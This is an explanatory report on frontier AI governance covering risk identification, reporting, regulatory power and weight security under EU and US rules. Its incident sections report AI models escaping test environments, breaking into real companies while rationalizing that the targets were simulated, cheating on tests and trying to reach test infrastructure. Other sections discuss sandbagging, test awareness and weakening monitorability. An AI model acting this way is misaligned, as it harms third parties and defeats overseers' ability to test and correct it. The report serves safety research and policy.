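# Requirements for an effective AI governance mechanism: finding risks, reporting and responding to them, and securing access to models

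## What a governance mechanism for advanced AI has to do

A governance mechanism for advanced AI is the rules, institutions and procedures through which a society tries to keep its most capable AI systems from causing severe harm. It includes statutes, regulators, auditors, companies' own safety policies, and the phone line an engineer can call when a test goes wrong. Most of these arrangements are only a few years old. By December 2026, the European Union and three US states had enacted laws on the most capable models, the heads of six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the US president, and members of Congress had proposed several bills.

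### Frontier models and the people around them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because which models qualify keeps changing, legislators often use the amount of computation that went into training as a substitute. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run of that size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

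The weights of a model are the numbers it learned in training. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as the values that scale the signals passing between a network's artificial neurons. A developer starts with more or less random values and runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the network, repeatedly measuring the error in its predictions and adjusting the weights to reduce it. The resulting weights are stored as a file. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, the file takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive.

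Someone who copies that file gets the model's abilities without the expense of training. They need powerful chips to run it, but not the developer's permission, and they escape the controls on the developer's servers, such as request filters, logs and account closures. Further training can also remove the model's refusals of dangerous requests. Some developers publish their weights, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

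A model's life has seven stages, and different people can see or change the model at each one. During design, the developer chooses the model's size and training data. Training then takes weeks or months, in the developer's own data centre or one rented from a cloud provider. The cloud provider can see how much computation a customer uses and can refuse to supply more. The developer's staff, and sometimes outsiders, then test the model. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before release.

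Before release, and sometimes instead of it, the developer uses the model internally to write code or run experiments, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Release can mean a public app, access for a short list of customers, or downloadable weights. During operation, deployers (the hospitals, banks and software firms that build products on the model) and their users find out what it does in practice, while the developer watches for abuse and issues updates. At retirement, the developer switches the model off, but the weights remain a target for theft until someone deletes them.

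A regulator can act at any of these stages, but only on the parties the law covers. So far, US state laws have mostly covered developers. According to CSIS, California's and New York's statutes place duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered computing providers and auditors.

### Three sources of severe harm

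People can misuse a model. When they do, the model does exactly what they ask. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only restricted access to Mythos, a model that can find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems. Engineers who maintain those systems can use the findings to fix them, but criminals can use the same findings to break in. A capability that can serve both purposes is called dual-use.

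A model can also do harm that no one asked for. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents in which their models also went beyond the test environment (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). None of these incidents involved a malicious user whom the developers could have screened out.

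The remaining source of risk is theft of the model. Suppose an employee with wide access copies the weights of an unreleased model and sells them to a foreign intelligence service. No one has been harmed yet, but the buyer can now misuse the model, and if it behaves dangerously on its own, the people who understand it best can no longer stop it.

The distinction matters because a safeguard against one source of risk may do nothing about another. For example, checking customers' identities does not stop a model from breaking out of a test environment. The sources can also overlap. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server would be both acting against its developer's wishes and stealing the weights.

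### A chain of requirements

Suppose a developer's new model becomes able, partway through training, to break into the control systems of water utilities. To prevent harm, someone has to discover this ability and report it to a person or agency able to act on it. That person or agency has to act in time, and no copy of the model can get loose in the meantime.

The mechanism fails if any of these links is missing. If nobody runs the right test, the company releases the model in good faith and learns of the ability from the news. If the company runs the test but keeps the result to itself, it can hold the model back, but it cannot repair the utilities' equipment, and a competitor's model may have the same ability a few months later. If the company reports to an agency with no engineers and no legal powers, nobody acts on the report. If the agency is competent and responds, but a thief has already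 copied the weights, the utilities are repairing their systems when an attacker already has the model. Securing the weights is not enough by itself either, since a company that has never measured the danger will sooner or later release the model to its customers.

If each of the four links holds 90% of the time, and they fail independently, the whole chain holds 0.9⁴ of the time, or about 66%. If one link holds only 30% of the time, the chain holds about 22% of the time, and making the other three links perfect would raise that only to 30%. These figures are invented, and the independence is doubtful because a company that is careless about testing is probably careless about security too. Even so, effort helps most when it is spent on the weakest link, which need not be the one that gets the most attention.

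Timing can be put in the same way. Let F be the time it takes to find a dangerous ability after it appears, T the time to tell someone able to respond, and A the time that person needs to reduce the risk. Let L be the lead time, the period before a hostile person, or the model itself, can put the ability to harmful use. Prevention then requires that

F + T + A < L.

If finding a risk takes two weeks, reporting it takes three days and repairs take six months, a developer that withholds its model and is a year ahead of its rivals has time to spare. If the model is stolen in the second month, the lead time L falls to two months and the inequality fails, however well everyone else performs. Control over copies therefore belongs in the chain, even though it is not a step in handling a report, because it determines how long the other steps may take. For unintended actions, L can be close to zero.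 In the Claude cases, the models reached real systems during the tests, so any lead time had to come from the containment around the tests.

Attackers learn what to look for and what to steal when someone publicly announces that a model can do something dangerous. A governance mechanism must therefore alert defenders, those able to reduce the risk, before the news spreads, usually through a coordinator that receives and sorts the reports.

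The United States in mid-2024 shows what a chain with weak links looks like. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 2023, already obliged some developers to report to the federal government, yet there were four gaps:

- Evaluation: tests for dangerous abilities were immature, and experts did not agree on which abilities counted as dangerous.
- Reporting: company staff, contracted testers and independent researchers all had reasons to keep quiet.
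- Coordination: the order's reporting channel limited what the government could do with the information it received.
- Defence: no agency clearly owned the newer risks, such as models that act autonomously or deceive their overseers.

The evaluation gap concerns finding risks, the reporting and coordination gaps concern telling others about them, and the defence gap concerns acting on them. None of the four covers stolen or copied models, though a report gives defenders useful time only if hostile actors do not yet know of the reported ability or cannot yet obtain a model that has it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. CAISI's testing agreements and state laws on incident reporting have since narrowed parts of the gaps, but a new federal order in June 2026 made early government access to models voluntary.

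### What counts as effective

A governance mechanism can have every required part on paper and still fail. Five criteria distinguish effective mechanisms from ineffective ones: coverage, speed, reliability of evidence, power to act, and burden on beneficial use.

Coverage is the share of dangerous situations that the rules reach, counted across developers, models, stages of a model's life and sources of harm. According to a CSIS comparison that runs to June 2026, the EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any US state law, partly because it defines catastrophe more broadly. The US bills set the threshold at roughly 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, while the EU also counts infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm. Rules that are broad in one respect can still have gaps in another. For instance, rules that listed many kinds of harm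 but applied only from public release would have missed incidents that occurred in testing.

Speed is the left-hand side of the inequality above, and it only makes sense to judge it against the lead time. A 72-hour deadline for incident reports, such as New York has adopted, is quick for a flaw that will take attackers a month to exploit but slow for a model already loose in someone's network. Laws also take time to come into effect. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judged the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills they compared, but called time its biggest problem because most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

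A governance mechanism also needs reliable evidence, meaning test results and incident reports that are likely to be right and hard for interested parties to manipulate. False reassurance lets a dangerous model be released. False alarms also do damage, because an agency that has chased many of them will be slow to act on the next warning. Legislators have not settled who should produce the evidence. California lets developers decide whether to hire an outside auditor and requires only that they disclose the choice. Illinois requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* contrasts it with California and New York on this point.

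People disagree most sharply about the power to act, meaning the legal authority, staff and technical means to change what happens to a model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument has merit, since lawmakers who write today's tests into law risk making companies pass obsolete ones, and a public safety plan gives employees, journalists and courts a standard to hold a company to. But publication helps with finding and reporting risks far more than with acting on them. If a company released a model despite an alarming test result, a law that required only disclosure would tell the public about the danger without reducing it. The three federal bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would all let the government block a dangerous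 model. State legislators have moved away from the most drastic power of this kind. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York requires companies to be able to shut a model down fully, the duty that made SB 1047 so controversial.

A governance mechanism should also be judged by how much beneficial use it prevents. Without this criterion, a ban on frontier models would rank best, because it scores well on all the others. Mechanisms can burden users with compliance work and delay, but the greater loss is the good uses that never happen. For example, software maintainers who cannot use a model like Mythos leave flaws in place that someone else may find. In June 2026, the US government barred non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, both Anthropic models. Such an order is quick and enforceable, but it excludes a foreign hospital's security team as well as spies.

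The criteria conflict with one another. An agency that waits for solid evidence loses time, and rules with wider coverage include developers whose models aren't dangerous. A mechanism therefore has no single score. Two people who agree on all the facts may still rate the same law differently because they disagree about how to weigh a month's delay to a useful product against a small chance of disaster.

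### The instruments in December 2026

The available instruments differ in legal force. A statute is binding from the date it takes effect. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they meet their mandatory duties under the AI Act. The White House accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The White House has since, however, given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

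The three state laws are very similar. According to KPMG's alert on the laws, California's took effect on 1 January 2026 and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, except for its framework and audit duties, which start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Bills in Congress are still changing week by week. The original FRONTIER Act went to a House committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and Representative Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline the same day (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff issued a release on the MONITOR Act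 on 3 December (carried by Targeted News Service). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have a separate bill and were pressing for a vote on it in September (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

| Instrument | Place | Legal status | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | European Union | Binding law | 2 August 2025 |
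| Code of Practice for general-purpose models | European Union | Voluntary route to compliance with the Act | 10 July 2025 (publication) |
| Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | California | Law in force | 1 January 2026 |
| Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act | New York | Law, not yet in force | 1 January 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Illinois | Law, not yet in force | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 |
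| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | United States | Voluntary commitment | 29 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | US House | Pending bill, under revision | None |
| SAFE AI Act | US House | Discussion draft | None |
| MONITOR Act | US Senate | Pending bill | None |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | US Senate | Pending bill | None |

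## Finding risks at each stage of a model's life

Finding a risk involves three tasks that are easily confused. Risk identification means working out what could go wrong, as when a developer's engineers notice that a new model can write working attacks on hospital software. Risk analysis means estimating how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. In this example, the developer would estimate how often criminals would use the model that way and how much harm the outages would do. Risk acceptance means deciding whether to go ahead given those estimates, which here means deciding whether to release the model.

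Mistakes in identifying risks are hard to repair later. According to the playbook from NIST, the US standards agency, a risk is typically scored by multiplying its impact by its likelihood, which is impossible for a harm nobody has thought of.

### The procedure in the EU Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) arranges the three tasks in a loop. It covers models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones on the EU market. The chairs who drafted the chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their opening statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text.

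A developer that signs the Code starts by listing risks. It must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must then look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using what it knows about its own model, similar models, past incidents and near misses. An appendix helps by listing possible sources of risk. Fourteen are capabilities, such as operating autonomously, and 10 are propensities, which are tendencies in how a model behaves, such as acting without regard to the law. Another 13 concern the model's circumstances, including the tools it can use and how many people use it.

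For each risk on the list, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. It then gathers outside information, for example from incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews, and tests the model. The testers have to bring out the model's best performance, using tools and effort at least equal to a likely attacker's, and reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most such tests. The developer uses the results to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, which can be expressed as a number or a word such as "moderate".

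The developer must set its criteria for acceptable risk in advance, normally as tiers of capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's current capabilities. The developer also leaves a safety margin, because the tests may have understated the model's abilities, the model may improve later, and users may get around the safeguards. If the risk is too high, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risk. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this process repeats until every identified risk is acceptable.

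The developer must complete a full round before putting the model on the market, and another whenever it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Such reasons include new tools, a new kind of use, a serious incident or near miss with a similar model, and the discovery of better tests. For its most capable models, the developer must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report every six months unless, for instance, nothing has changed. Between full rounds, the developer runs lighter, often automated tests at trigger points it has chosen, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation.

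Much of this depends on the developer's judgement. It chooses the trigger points and defines the tiers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the developer also decides which changes are "material" enough to require a reassessment. The Code leaves a careless company plenty of discretion, but it requires a written justification, which the AI Office can compare with what happens later.

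### Threat models and capability thresholds

A threat model is a structured account of how an AI model could lead to harm: who would attack, what they would attack, which steps they would take, and where the AI would help them. The Code calls this "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards are required. The threat model comes first because it shows which ability matters. If criminals already have plenty of stolen passwords but few people who can find new software flaws, the threshold should cover finding flaws rather than writing fraudulent emails to steal passwords.

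A template that the evaluation group METR wrote for developers following the Code sets the unacceptable tier for cyber offence at a model that can carry out cyberattacks autonomously. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets them choose the levels. Its definition of catastrophic risk is also narrower than the EU's description of cyber offence, because it includes a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a skilled criminal used a model to find flaws and directed each step would seem to fall outside that clause, whereas the Code covers any significant lowering of the barriers for attackers.

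Thresholds are attractive because a company commits to them before it has a finished product to sell, and because a test can show whether a model has crossed one. However, crossing a threshold does not show how large the risk is. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that a developer who measures only capability cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are sufficient. They propose estimating harm from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

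A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an attack on a factory has three steps: entering the network, spreading through it and shutting down the machines. The chance of success is a chain of conditional probabilities, in which each step assumes that the previous one has worked:

P(success) = P(entry) × P(spread, given entry) × P(shutdown, given spread).

Suppose these probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 without AI, so that 1% of attempts succeed. If 20 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, an average of one attempt succeeds each year. If each success causes $10 million in harm, the expected harm is $10 million a year.

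Now suppose a developer finds that its new model solves 60% of a set of test problems on finding and exploiting software flaws. It asks security experts how a model with that score would affect real attacks. They estimate that the chance of entry would rise to 0.4, each group would make ten attempts instead of five, and ten more groups would join in. Each attempt's chance of success would double to 2%, so six of the 300 attempts a year would be expected to succeed, causing $60 million in expected harm. If identity checks could keep the ten new groups away from the model, the expected harm would fall to $40 million, so the developer could value that safeguard at about $20 million a year.

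Only the 60% figure comes from a test. Records of past attacks can inform the figures for the world without AI, but everything that links the test score to criminals' behaviour is a guess. If the experts had expected 90 groups instead of 30, the result would have been $180 million.

Murray and colleagues had this difficulty when they applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of them, nine human experts gave estimates, discussed their differences and then estimated again. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, and the spread grew as the test tasks became harder. The researchers also had language models act as experts, and these often predicted a smaller effect from AI than the humans did. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI.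 However, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

This is a good reason to keep thresholds as the trigger for action, because a company can dispute a guess about criminal groups for months. The estimates are more useful for setting the thresholds and choosing the safeguards attached to them. People who disagree about a risk can also use the estimates to find which number they disagree on.

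### One ability from design to retirement

The ability to find software flaws shows how much a developer can learn at each stage, and what it will probably miss.

At the design stage, the developer has no model to test, but it can extrapolate from its earlier models and the computation it plans to use. The Code requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. If each generation has found harder flaws than the last, the developer can prepare isolated test machines and better security before training begins. Such a forecast will miss an ability that appears abruptly and can't account for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

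During training, the developer can save the model at intervals and run automated tests on each saved version. A rising score on a fixed set of problems that involve finding flaws is an early warning. A low score is less informative because quick tests give the model little help, and further training or better tools may later bring out abilities the tests missed.

Thorough testing comes next. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the company's cyber tests back to February 2025, when it gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a set of 40 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic later added tests of whether a model can find new vulnerabilities. Testers usually switch off the safeguards that customers will face, to measure what the underlying model can do. These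 tests still differ from a real attack, where there may be no flaw to find and the defenders may notice and respond.

Once the company's engineers start using the model, they see how it behaves over weeks of work on real code. It may find flaws that no tester planted, and may exploit one if it has permission to change live systems. But employees have little reason to use it to attack others, so internal use reveals much more about unintended actions than about misuse.

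Once a model is released, some users will try to defeat its safeguards. The developer can admit vetted users first and widen access as evidence comes in, which the Code lists as a possible safety measure. Software maintainers in the first group can tell the developer how many of the reported flaws are real, but they can't show how well the safeguards hold against criminals, who are not in the group.

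A model's abilities can keep growing after release without new training, for example when someone connects it to better tools for analysing programs. The developer can collect users' reports, pay people who find weaknesses, analyse logs in ways that protect privacy, and search malware collections and online forums for signs of abuse. However, it has no logs of what people do with weights they have downloaded. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards.

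When a developer retires a model, people stop using it and the Code's duty to monitor it ends, but a signatory must keep the model's documentation for at least ten years after the model went on the market. Old records can still reveal past incidents. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The developer also does not know what the stored weights could do with tools that did not exist when it last tested them. Someone has to know that the weights still exist, so the complete inventory of models that NIST recommends matters even for models nobody uses.

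### When the test itself does the damage

The Opus 4.6 case is one of four Claude incidents Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026. In all four, the harm occurred during cybersecurity tests of the kind Anthropic runs before release.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then began searching 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By the next day, it had found three incidents. It found a fourth in a further set of transcripts that the first search had missed.

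All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online.

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four separate runs it attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning recognized the target as real, but it carried on.
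- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.
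- The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had changed its view, and it now describes two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task. Its researchers re-ran the Mythos 5 transcript from various points with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model's actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In re-runs, the research model usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to hide evidence. It widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other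 case as severe. These are Anthropic's own findings, though it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave it no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never run a cyber exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted bounds. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how well these rates predict real-world behaviour.

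The January incident went undiscovered for seven months, and the earliest of the others, in April, for about three. These discoveries came months too late to provide any lead time. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

Testing can still be the right way to look for danger despite this mistake in setting up a network, since a properly isolated test would have revealed the same recklessness without harming anyone. But testers sometimes need the real internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's own tests, in which it had deliberately been given internet access. Some precautions therefore have to be in place before anyone tests a powerful model. Testers should verify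 that the environment is sealed, or limit and watch the access they grant, and they should monitor runs as they happen. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated.

Theft is another reason not to wait for release, since it can happen before the developer has finished measuring what the model can do.

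### The case for covering internal use

Kwon and Casper argue that rules that take effect only when a model is released miss some of its riskiest uses, which happen inside the company that built it. Companies often give their own staff "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They may also let an internal model read private code, change experimental software or start training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had by then said that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. A fault in such a model can affect both that model and the next one.

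Outsiders also have fewer ways to discover problems with a model that a company keeps to itself. Without customers to complain about it, outside researchers to probe it or journalists to write about it, regulators depend on what the company chooses to tell them. One of the models in the Claude incidents was an internal research model, and the public knows about it because Anthropic disclosed it.

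California's law explicitly covers internal use. A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework describing how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" internally. The framework must also explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

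These duties have two weak points. The statute doesn't define "extensively", so a company could have a dozen engineers run a model on its most sensitive systems and say that the use was not extensive. Kwon and Casper note that the state also receives summaries but not the test data behind them. They find that New York's law leaves "extensively" undefined too.

Whether the EU's AI Act applies to internal use is still an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Kwon and Casper think it probably does, because the Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use and exempts only those built and used solely for scientific research. Signatories to the Code promise to assess risks along the whole life cycle and to proceed with a model's "development", "use" or sale only if the risks are acceptable. But the only firm deadline for a full assessment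 and the detailed report to the AI Office is the day the model goes on the market, so a model that stays inside the company could go through the lighter tests alone.

Developers have reasonable objections to going further. An internal model may change every day, and a company can't repeat a 20-day assessment after each change. Publishing details of unreleased models would also help competitors and help thieves choose what to steal. California's legislators accepted the objection about secrecy. According to a California Legislature analysis, they removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential.

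To deal with the pace of change, a rule could require a new assessment when a model gains a new kind of permission, such as access to live systems or the ability to start training runs, but not after small adjustments. The Code already allows developers to define trigger points by a model's access. One House discussion draft would make large developers' frameworks cover decisions about both internal and external deployment, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

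### Risks that nobody has listed

A sceptic could say that the procedure covers only the harms a company can imagine, and that the worst surprises will be harms it did not imagine. The company writes scenarios for the harms it foresees, designs tests for those scenarios and sets thresholds on the tests. A model can pass every test and still do something nobody considered. The procedure may even make matters worse if a long record of passed tests persuades executives that they have looked everywhere.

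The Claude incidents partly support this objection. The Code's compulsory list included cyberattacks and loss of control a year before Anthropic found the incidents, and Anthropic had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in its earlier models. The general categories were therefore known, but not the specific scenario in which a model reaches the real internet during an exercise and rationalizes treating it as fake. Adding more categories to the list would not have helped much.

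The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to include open-ended testing, in which testers explore a model without a fixed question and look for unexpected behaviour. Monitoring after release serves the same purpose and involves far more people. The Code also protects independent evaluators who follow its conditions from retaliation, and a developer can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. Companies differ in how seriously they search for unknown risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared their policies and found that one company held expert workshops to identify new threats and then designed tests for them, while another's framework had no explicit process for finding unknown risks. For some companies, the institute could find no published safety framework.

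Open-ended searching works. Anthropic found its incidents by searching transcripts for signs of internet access, without predicting what the models would do. But it started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, when the harm was months old. Monitoring can discover an unknown risk only after something has happened. That is tolerable when the first occurrence is small, as with a malicious package that disappears after an hour. But monitoring is a poor defence against a harm that spreads quickly or can't be undone, such as the release of a pathogen.

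For harms of that kind, developers need precautions that work even when nobody has predicted the danger, such as sealed test environments, narrow permissions and a gradual release. These precautions have drawbacks, because a model without internet access is less useful and harder to test realistically. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

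## Independent checks on a developer's risk findings

Preparing for an outside check exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the fourth of its Claude incidents in August because staff gathering transcripts to share with METR came across test runs that the search had missed.

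How much support a finding needs depends on what people will do with it. Suppose one test suggests that a new model can break into the control systems of water utilities. The developer can reasonably delay the release for a week to repeat the test, because it loses only that week if the result was a false alarm. A finding that the model can't break in, and is therefore safe to release, needs much stronger support, because the developer may be unable to undo a mistaken release.

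A reassuring finding can be wrong because the testers checked the wrong thing, such as trying the model on office networks but never on controllers that run pumps. They may have chosen the right test but failed to bring out what the model can do or how it normally behaves. The people who interpreted the results may also have wanted the model to pass.

### Testing the right thing

Outside checks usually examine one model at release, so they miss models used only inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was instead a pilot assessment of misalignment among the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally during one month. A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for this kind of risk than checks on a single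 model at release.

An assessment also has to cover how safeguards run in practice, because a test of how well a filter recognizes dangerous requests doesn't show whether the filter is running everywhere it should. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised an earlier estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after it discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content.

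### Measuring real ability and behaviour

A test that is too easy can't show the limits of a model's abilities. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, and METR concluded that these tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

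Test scores can overstate or understate a model's abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has caught models cheating in ability tests, which can inflate their scores. In one cyber test that a misconfiguration had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's research from January, reports that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but that AISI had no evidence of them doing so unprompted.

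Another weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may act differently if it thinks it is being tested. AISI found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspected nothing, testers who ran 1,000 tasks would expect to see 50 cases of misbehaviour. If it suspected a test in 960 of those tasks, they would expect to see only two cases, and about 13% of the time they would see none. They would typically report a misbehaviour rate of 0.2%, when the rate in ordinary use would be 5%, or 25 times as high.

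The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves well only when it expects to be watched. A model can suspect that it is in a test and still act as it otherwise would. It may also suspect the same during real work, in which case its behaviour in tests is a fair guide to its behaviour there. But a model that behaves well only when it expects to be watched would produce much the same good test results as a well-behaved one, so those results are weak grounds for reassurance.

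Bad test results are harder for a developer to dismiss by arguing that the model acted harmfully only because it treated the situation as having no real consequences. In the Claude incidents, models kept treating the situation that way while they were attacking real companies.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, and AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test. Developers can also monitor models doing real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and audits that search for misbehaviour.

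Monitoring has its own problems, though. Monitors often read a model's visible reasoning, the text in which it works through a task. AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without this text, and have become better at controlling its content when asked to. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected. Evaluators therefore can't simply replace doubtful tests with monitoring, and need to compare the two.

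### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models at "low", up from "very low" in the previous edition. Its argument rests partly on the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop catastrophic harm from milder kinds of misalignment. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

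On 20 October, METR published an outside review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

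The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models in July had indeed been low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The public version also left out examples that had made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

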